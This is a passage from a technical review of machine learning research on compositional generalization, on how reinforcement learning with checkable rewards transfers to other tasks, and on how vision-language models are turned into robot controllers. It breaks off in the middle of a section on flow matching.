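Connectionists, who defended neural networks, mostly replied either that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that better networks could be more systematic. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) credits Paul Smolensky with showing in 1990 that lists of numbers, which are all a network has to work with, can hold symbolic structures without losing information. A network can therefore represent who loves whom. Smolensky's result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces a network that does this, so experiments have to test it.

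### The SCAN test

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) designed a small artificial language called SCAN to test whether models can combine skills they learned separately. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions.

In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the second half is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning a full circle to the left and walking after each quarter turn, so it becomes LTURN WALK four times. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping, so it becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP, for a total of 11 actions. A learner that knows what each word does can work out any command in the language this way.

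Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The scores depended greatly on which commands they held back.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
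| "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2% |

The last two rows pose the same problem, but their scores differ because the networks had plenty of practice at producing LTURN in context. That action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only as the answer to the one-word command "jump". When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training data, the score on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%. With 32 it reached 88.4%, but a person who knew what "twice" meant wouldn't need that many examples to work out "jump twice".

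Oddly, one network that did well on "turn left" followed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

Nothing in the training data indicated that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk", and Lake and Baroni accept that they may have been asking too much of the networks. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that a model had to produce the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well on the reversed version. A high score on SCAN is therefore rather weak evidence of a general ability to combine parts.

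### Practice at using new words

Six years later, the same two researchers nearly eliminated the "jump" failure in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). With ordinary training, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, got 99.27% of the "jump" test wrong. The same architecture got 0.22% wrong when trained with a method the researchers call meta-learning for compositionality.

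The method trains the network to learn in context through many small exercises. Each exercise gives the network a few commands with their answers, then a new command to answer. For SCAN, the meanings of the words change between exercises, so "jump" might stand for WALK in one and LOOK in the next. Because a memorised meaning is useless in the next exercise, the network can lower its loss only by taking the meaning of "jump" from the current examples and applying "twice" or "around left" to it.

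Lake and Baroni also compared the method with people, using made-up words and coloured circles. For example, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for repeating the previous word's circle three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. After studying 14 examples, 25 people followed new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, which is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put typical human mistakes into its training data.

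The network still failed every command in the SCAN test of longer action sequences. In COGS, a test of turning sentences into logical formulas, it also failed every item of three kinds that had new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new exercise resembles the training exercises, even if its particular words are new.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity, and cites unsystematic behaviour reported in a direct response to the 2023 paper. The two positions are closer than they look. A standard network can learn to use a new word systematically, which many critics had doubted. But the same network failed almost completely after ordinary training, so its design doesn't guarantee systematicity, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's original point.

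### Counting combinations

SCAN's designers knew exactly what their networks had trained on, but people who test large language models rarely know this. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests models on combinations of skills so unusual that most can't have been in the training data.

"Skill-Mix" lists 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing. Its test picks a set number of skills and one topic at random, then asks a model for a few sentences that show all the skills on that topic. In one case, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. It wrote about a duellist who boasted that his victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". A language model marks the answers, and people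 check a sample of the marks.

The number of ways to choose k skills from N is

C(N, k) = N! / (k! · (N − k)!)

With 101 skills, there are 5,050 pairs but 79,208,745 sets of five. Each set can go with any of 100 topics, which makes about 7.9 billion possible requests.

That number isn't enough by itself, because the web may well contain more than 7.9 billion short passages. The argument also depends on the skills and topics being rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that each skill appears in 1 passage in 100, the topic appears in 1 in 100,000, and they occur independently. The chance that a passage contains all five skills and the topic is (1/100)⁵ × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10¹⁵, so a trillion passages would contain only 0.001 such passages on average. With three skills, a trillion passages would contain about ten, so the model's training data might have included one.

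Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and more than half with six, used a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training data. They couldn't find similar evidence for any other model at the time, and most models struggled with even three skills.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that skills occur independently. Advertisements often use metaphor and exaggeration together, so some combinations are much more common than the calculation implies. Common skills also seem to make the test easier. When Yu and colleagues removed 17 skills that appeared often in web text, most models did much worse. Still, co-occurrence is very unlikely to account for most random sets of six skills on a random topic.

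Smaller models can also learn to combine skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 13 billion weights on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4. Some texts showed one of 101 skills, while others combined two or three skills from a subset of 53 literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the model on combinations of the other 48 skills, such as logic and everyday physics, which it had practised only one at a time.

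The model got full marks on 4% of requests to combine three of these skills before fine-tuning and on 37% afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the single-skill texts alone, it improved from 46% to 87% on single skills but reached only 5% on three. Training on separate skills was therefore not enough, but training on some combinations did carry over to others, much as instruction tuning on some tasks carries over to other tasks. GPT-4 had written the training texts and marked the answers, so Zhao, Kaur and colleagues repeated the marking with Claude 3 Opus, and the new marks supported their findings.

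### Familiar fragments and multiplying errors

Dziri and colleagues (2023) take a more pessimistic view in *Faith and Fate*. They tested models on problems with many dependent steps, including multiplying whole numbers and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones. They argue that a model solves such problems by matching parts of the calculation to parts that appeared in its training data, so it does well when the parts are familiar even though it hasn't learned the procedure that connects them.

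SCAN's random split shows how much familiar parts can help a network handle new commands. The networks had never seen the command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", but each half had appeared 83 times in other training commands.

Skill-Mix doesn't refute this view, because the two tests require different kinds of combination. A paragraph about duelling can include a metaphor and a piece of physics without the physics depending on exactly how the metaphor is worded. In multiplication, each step uses the result of an earlier one, so a wrong carry makes the answer wrong. Yu and colleagues count a text as new if its mix of skills and topic is new, even if the model made it from familiar pieces, whereas Dziri and colleagues consider reliance on familiar pieces to be the problem.

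Their other argument is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a problem takes n steps, then the probability of getting everything right is

P = pⁿ

If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it will get a 20-step calculation right 36% of the time and a 60-step calculation only 5% of the time. Even with a much smaller error rate per step, the chance of a correct answer falls close to zero if the problem is long enough.

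The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that steps fail independently and that a wrong step stays wrong. A model that checks its work breaks the second assumption. Say the check finds and repairs a share c of the wrong steps, and spoils a share f of the right ones. The accuracy per step becomes

p′ = p · (1 − f) + (1 − p) · c

If the check repairs 80% of wrong steps and never changes a right one to a wrong one, p′ is 0.99 and the 60-step calculation succeeds 55% of the time instead of 5%. If it also makes 1% of the right steps wrong, success drops to about 31%. A model that misunderstands carrying will probably misunderstand it again when it checks, in which case c is close to zero and checking barely helps.

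Skill-Mix gives some evidence that checking helps. Yu and colleagues let each model look over its first answer, and the second was sometimes much better. GPT-4's first text about duelling had four sentences instead of three, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to recheck. Long calculations are harder, but a model has more ways to check them, such as dividing a product by one of its factors or running a short program.

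Failures at different steps can also be correlated. If a model gets every step right on 95% of problems and every step wrong on the other 5%, its average accuracy per step and its success rate on whole problems are both 95%, however long the problems are.

Models can also fail more often than the formula predicts. After the full fine-tuning, the Llama-2 model of Zhao, Kaur and colleagues got full marks on 96% of single-skill requests. If skills failed independently, it should have got full marks on about 88% of three-skill requests, but it did so on only 37%. Part of the shortfall may come from the length limit, which allows fewer sentences than skills. Even so, a model can be good at each skill and still do poorly at combining them, and the product of step accuracies doesn't account for this.

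### When more data and larger models help

In 2022, the evidence on whether larger models are better at combining skills was mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion weights on turning sentences into formal expressions. After fine-tuning, larger models were generally no better at new combinations, and sometimes worse. When the models learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but the largest generally still did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models.

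Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, are more optimistic. They built artificial families of tasks so that they could control which combinations appeared in training. In the main family, each task combines a few modules, which are grids of numbers, from a fixed set. The chosen grids, each scaled by its own strength, are added together to form the weights of a small network. The model receives an input and a description of the task, and has to predict the small network's output. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three, not counting differences in strength.

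They trained plain networks on some of the combinations and tested them on others. Networks did better on the held-out combinations when the training covered more tasks, and larger networks did better given enough data. The number of training tasks needed for good results also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and tasks that combined up to three of them, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. They did about as well whether the description was a list of the modules, a sentence or a few worked examples, though some kinds required a larger network.

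Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate any task in such a family by combining modules, with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many neurons. The proof shows that such a network exists, but it is not known whether training is guaranteed to find it.

The training data also had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only in combination with each other, because then several different rules would fit the data equally well. Scores fell when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

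SCAN's "jump" test seems to break the second condition, since "jump" never appears in training with any other word. If the result carries over to SCAN, the networks' failure had more to do with the training commands than with the networks, and a larger network trained on the same commands would probably fail too. Changing the words' meanings between exercises, as Lake and Baroni did in 2023, avoids the problem because each word appears in many combinations.

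It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a list of the modules that make up web text, so nobody can check whether the text covers them well enough. *COGITAO* (2025) tested their conclusion on visual puzzles and found no noticeable improvement on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million weights. Those models are very small and the amount of training data stayed the same, so the result is stronger evidence against increasing size alone than against increasing size and data together.

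### Skills that appear only in the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, asked whether a model can learn two skills from its prompt and combine them, whereas the models in the earlier studies had learned the separate skills in training. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks, using arbitrary symbols for the skills so that the models couldn't have learned the symbols' meanings in pretraining.

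In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means "swap them", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The model has to answer "* Rich Humble #". The opposites are "Poor" and "Proud", so after the swap the correct answer is "Proud Poor". The prompt contains examples of each skill alone and usually some that combine them.

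More examples of the combination helped, but adding examples of the single skills generally made the models worse. When the number of examples for each skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B, a Meta model from 2023, fell by 7.5%. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of an operation the prompt contained, the more likely they were to do that one alone. They seemed to copy the operation from examples with a matching symbol, without combining the two steps when both symbols appeared.

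Adding the intermediate step to the examples of the combination didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting the single-skill examples as incomplete examples of the whole task, with a special mark in place of each missing step. This format identified which step each example belonged to.

The models know the opposite of "rich" and can swap two words, so they seem to fail less because they lack the skills than because they don't apply them in response to the prompt. The prompts were also rather unhelpful, because they gave the examples in random order and didn't explain what the symbols did. A person would probably work it out, but an ordinary user would just ask for the opposites in reverse order. Most of the models date from 2023, and the newest were a Llama 3.3 model and two models distilled from DeepSeek's, so we can't infer from these results how the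 strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Training on combinations

Web text contains many examples of single skills but far fewer that need several at once. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore generated examples that combine skills. They labelled existing instructions with the skills each needs and grouped skills that often occur together. Their method, STEPS, starts from one skill and adds others that are as different as possible while still making sense together. A language model then writes an instruction and a response that use them all.

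They fine-tuned three pairs of open models on about 4,000 such examples and tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an instruct model, which its developer had already instruction-tuned.

| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.7 | 35.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
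| Llama-3-8B | −25.7 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −22.7 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 29.0 |

The base models improved greatly and the instruct models hardly at all. Base models still had to learn to answer requests, which may account for much of their gain, rather than any ability to combine skills. One result from Wei, Du and colleagues counts against this explanation. Llama-3-8B scored −22.75 on WildBench after training on 4,000 single-skill instructions, and 23.91 when they added 500 instructions with two skills each. But the added instructions may also have had longer or better responses, and WildBench doesn't separate skill combinations that were in the training data from those that weren't. The experiment by Zhao, Kaur and colleagues is less ambitious but gives better evidence that the ability to combine skills carries over. Models can also learn to combine skills through reinforcement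 learning, which the next section covers.

Wei, Du and colleagues used the same method to build SkillBench, a test whose tasks require two to seven skills. Scores are out of 10.

| Model | 2 skills | 4 skills | 6 skills | 7 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.69 | 8.84 | 8.66 | 8.17 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.42 | 8.08 | 8.19 | 8.00 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.87 | 7.89 | 7.59 | 6.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.50 | 4.89 | 5.29 | 5.16 |

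GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro decline beyond four skills, but DeepSeek-v3.2 stays roughly level until a small drop at seven, and Qwen2.5-32B scores higher with seven skills than with four. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that every model declines consistently beyond four skills. The differences between models are much larger than the differences between two skills and seven.

Several older findings about what models cannot do therefore no longer hold. In 2023 most chatbots struggled to fit three skills into a short text, whereas the strongest models on SkillBench do almost as well on tasks that need six skills as on tasks that need two. The two tests define skills differently, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is clear. The "jump" test no longer shows a limit of neural networks, because a transformer with about 1.4 million weights can pass it after suitable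 training. The claim that errors must overwhelm any long calculation is also false for a model that reliably finds and repairs its mistakes.

Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a review broadly favourable to neural networks, notes that small changes to the input can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that the statistics of the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning. A model may therefore combine two skills correctly in one request but fail when the user rewords it, unlike a system that applied general rules.

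## What reinforcement learning on checkable tasks carries over

Instruction tuning gives a model good answers to copy, but for some tasks nobody has to write them, because a program can check the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on such tasks and rewards attempts that pass the check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this method the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer. Most of the training tasks are in mathematics and programming, so the method's value for other requests depends on how well the training transfers.

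### Sample, check, reweight

For each question, the model writes several answers with their working. A program picks out each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then works out an advantage A(x, y) for each answer y to a question x. This is the answer's reward minus the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The loss is

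L(π) = − E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], where the model π writes each answer y

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model can therefore learn only from questions it already gets right some of the time.

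Mathematics suits this method because its problems are well posed and the checker often has to compare only a single number, as Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Few everyday requests are this easy to check. For example, no program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Even in mathematics, a model that reasons badly but guesses the right answer gets the full reward. A later section covers the bad habits that can spread when models exploit flaws in a reward.

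### Changing the rules after training

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from a dataset. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a Llama model with 11 billion weights. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, choosing moves such as "north" in training and "slightly left" in the test.

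Other tests changed what the model saw but kept the rules the same. The model trained on cards in black suits and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities. All scores are percentages.

| What changed | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
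| Names of moves, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Names of moves, streets shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In every row, reinforcement learning helped and imitation hurt. But the gains on new card values were small, and the model still lost about 85% of those games. These gains depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The score on new card values rose by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but only about half a point with one.

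The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* overstates the case against imitation. The starting model had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and when Chu and colleagues skipped this step, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed because the base model produced rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. The imitation data also followed a single rule. FLAN and T0 also learned by imitation, but from dozens of datasets, and they carried their training over to new tasks. The paper is therefore better evidence against narrow imitation than against imitation in general. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks to the data to explain the gap between the two methods, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow it.

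Huan and colleagues tested a broader transfer, from mathematics to other subjects. They evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models, and most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains to other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained by imitation. Since the models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. They trained another with reinforcement learning, using only the correct answers as a guide.

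| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Explicit constraints (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation carried over to planning slightly better than reinforcement learning did, but it badly damaged the model's conversation and its ability to follow constraints. Some of these changes probably have more to do with format than with ability, since a base model still has to learn to answer questions. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up facts, imitation lowered the score from 35.7 to 2.3, which is so low that the model may have been answering in a form the scorer couldn't read.

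### Why copying another model does more damage

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trace this kind of forgetting to how far training moves a model from where it started. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

The sum runs over possible answers y, and the researchers average it over questions x from the new task. The result is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models. It becomes large if the original model favoured an answer that training has made very unlikely.

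Two models can do equally well at a task and still differ greatly on this measure. In one experiment, a small network labels pictures of digits as even or odd by naming a digit, and any digit of the same parity as the one pictured counts as correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "9" 20%. It could reach 98% accuracy by cutting "9" to 2% and scaling up the other two in proportion, for a divergence of 0.30. It could also reach 98% by answering "8" 97% of the time and "4" 1%, for a divergence of 2.60. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reweights answers the network already gives. Imitation trains the network to match a set of labels, so it ends up at the second solution if those labels are all "8".

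In the digit experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, whichever method the researchers used. In language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's own answers rather than from penalising its mistakes. This fits the results of Huan and colleagues, whose imitation data came from another model and moved the trained copy much further from the base.

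The language models in *RL's Razor* had only 3 billion weights. The researchers also trained one VLA in simulation to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. They don't know why a large shift on one task disturbs others. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps its old skills but doesn't necessarily gain new ones, so avoiding forgetting is only part of good transfer.

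### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

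Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0% of the time. Average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

The same pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of the trained model at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

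A model given 256 attempts could guess many answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

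Imitating a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k tested. Developers therefore face an awkward choice, because the method that adds new ways of reasoning also caused the damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, conclude that models can learn new skills by combining old ones, and disagree that reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already do. They used functions that transform strings of letters so that they could control what the model had learned. For example, g might double the last letter of a string and f might reverse the string, so f(g("cat")) is "ttac". The model first learned the functions one at a time. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then helped the model learn compositions withheld from the first stage, and the model applied this skill in new settings.

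Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only for a realistic number. A composition that the base model gets right once in 100 attempts is arguably an old ability, but one it gets right once in a billion is new for any practical purpose.

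The two experiments also gave the models different things to learn, and other results suggest that this matters. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of three to five arithmetic problems, each of which the model could solve separately. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the chains if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, and did nothing if it hadn't. *Select and Improve* notes the tension between this result and that of Yuan and colleagues. A possible explanation is that without any practice at chaining, almost no attempt at a long chain passes the check, so all the advantages are zero. Training on short combinations first would avoid this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that ordering the training tasks in a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

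Results in mathematics are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills and found strong gains on each skill but few on problems that required both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Primitives and Paths* cites similar work by Qin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model carry out solutions it can already plan.

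### Practising parts or whole tasks

Single skills are easier to check than long tasks, so a developer might train a model on single skills and hope it learns to combine them. He, Li and colleagues tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), using tasks on data structures such as lists. One group of tasks required a single operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. The other required a series of operations, such as making the same insertion, then deleting the first item, then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained models with 4 to 8 billion weights on one group or the other and tested them on both.

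Training on single operations barely helped with long series of insertions, and gave little or no gain when insertions and deletions alternated. It worked worst when the model had to solve separate branches of a problem and then merge them. Training on whole series improved performance on both the series and the single operations. In a small trial with software tools, training on single calls also transferred poorly to requests that needed several.

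He and colleagues explain this with a limit on how often a series of T steps can fail:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations. C measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that come up in a series, with lower values meaning better coverage. Under the formula's assumptions, C is at least T, the number of steps. With an error rate of 1%, 20 steps and perfect coverage, the failure rate is at most 20%. But if a situation comes up once in every series and makes up only one in 1,000 training examples, C is at least 1,000, and the formula guarantees nothing at that error rate. *Faith and Fate* multiplies step accuracies, which doesn't account for poor coverage.

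Even training on whole series carried over weakly when the new task needed a skill the model hadn't practised. After learning to build binary search trees, which sort single numbers, the model improved only slightly at a version that sorts points in two dimensions. Training directly on that version helped much more. Gains were also modest when the researchers kept the underlying problem but described it in ordinary language, as patients phoning to book appointments. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to give instructions in their own words. But the main experiments used only 30 training steps, so longer training might carry over better.

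### The cost to obedience

A reward for the correct answer doesn't depend on anything else the user asked for. If someone wants a solution in French and in under 100 words, three pages of English ending in the right number still receive the full reward. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test of whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models that reasoned better were often worse at following instructions. Training models to imitate long reasoning and training them with reinforcement learning both often weakened instruction-following, especially when the outputs were long. Simple fixes restored some of it, but the models then reasoned less well. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also describes reasoning models as tending to sacrifice instruction-following.

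The loss isn't inevitable. Huan and colleagues' model did about as well on IFEval after reinforcement learning as before, and only imitation caused a large drop. The two findings may be compatible, because IFEval doesn't require the model to solve a hard mathematics problem while following instructions. A model could keep to a word limit when writing a letter but not when working through a proof.

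There seem to be no published MathIF results for the strongest models of 2026, so it's unclear whether they still have this weakness. Developers can include constraint checks in the reward, but models trained this way still had trouble with the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench.

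## How a vision-language model becomes a robot controller

The training methods described so far produce models that answer in text, but a robot told to put the carrot on the plate needs a position for each of its joints, many times a second. Engineers first had a language model pick from a list of movements the robot had already learned. They later trained a single network to produce the movements directly, as today's vision-language-action models (VLAs) do.

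### Choosing from a list of skills

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) avoided this by restricting the model to skills the robot had already learned. Their system, Google's SayCan, had 551 skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

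In SayCan, the language model doesn't write a plan freely. It gives the probability that each skill's description, ℓ, is a good next step for the instruction, i. A second network, the value function, uses the robot's current state, s, to estimate whether the robot would complete the skill. It learned this through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts works as a probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

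p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(ℓ | i) · p(success | s, ℓ)

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the sponge" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| "Find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "Go to the table" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The robot looks for a sponge, and SayCan adds that step to the text and scores the options again. This repeats until "done" scores highest.

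Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 tasks and found that the feasibility scores nearly doubled its performance. A better language model also improved the robot without any change to its skills. Because the plan is a list of readable steps, a person can tell whether the robot chose the wrong step or carried out the right one badly.

The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so it doesn't account for failures that make things worse, such as when a robot tries to pick up a glass and drops and breaks it. A more basic limit is that the robot can only use the skills on its list. If none of them involves peeling, a better language model won't enable the robot to peel the carrot.

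### Writing movements as tokens

SayCan's language model plans using what it learned from the web, but the controllers that move the arm don't benefit from that knowledge. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) therefore trained vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, to output the robot's movements directly.

RT-2 describes each action with eight numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its rotation, one how far the gripper is open, and one whether the task is finished. All but the last are rounded to one of 256 levels, and each level has its own token. If the gripper could move up to 10 cm either way in one step, for example, level 128 would mean roughly no movement and level 192 would mean 5 cm in one direction. Each training example is an ordinary question and answer. The question is what action the robot should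 take to carry out the instruction, and the answer is the eight numbers as a string.

This let Brohan and colleagues train the model on robot demonstrations and web data together without changing its architecture. The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. When the model controls a robot, the software restricts it to tokens that stand for valid actions.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 was significantly better with unfamiliar objects, and it could follow some commands that the robot data didn't contain, such as putting an object on a particular number or icon. With an extra step of written reasoning, it could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. The web data had taught it new reasons to pick something up, but it could still only use movements like those in the demonstrations.

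The largest version had 55 billion weights, ran on remote servers and produced one to three actions a second. A version with 5 billion weights produced about five. These rates are fast enough to move a can across a table, but very slow for a task such as folding a shirt.

### A backbone and an action expert

π0.5 (2025) and its successor π0.7 (2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, each use two connected networks. A pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, called the action expert, uses the backbone's internal activations to produce the robot's movements.

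In π0.7, as Ai and colleagues describe it, the instruction "put the carrot on the plate" would go through these steps:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including recent ones that serve as a short memory. A vision encoder converts them to tokens.
2. The backbone, a Google model called Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, processes these tokens together with the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints.
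3. The action expert, which has 860 million weights, generates the next 50 commands at once. This is an action chunk, and on most of the company's robots it covers one second.
4. A simple controller drives the joints towards the positions in the chunk. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

Producing commands in chunks of 50 means the large network doesn't have to run for every small movement. The simplest version of π0.7 needs only 38 milliseconds per chunk on a single graphics processor. But the robot may follow a plan based on an old image for up to half a second, even if someone has just moved the plate.

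### What flow matching trains

The action expert produces exact values instead of rounded ones, using a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a chunk of movements in a few steps. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a 2026 study led by the Toyota Research Institute, use the same method. During training, they mix a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

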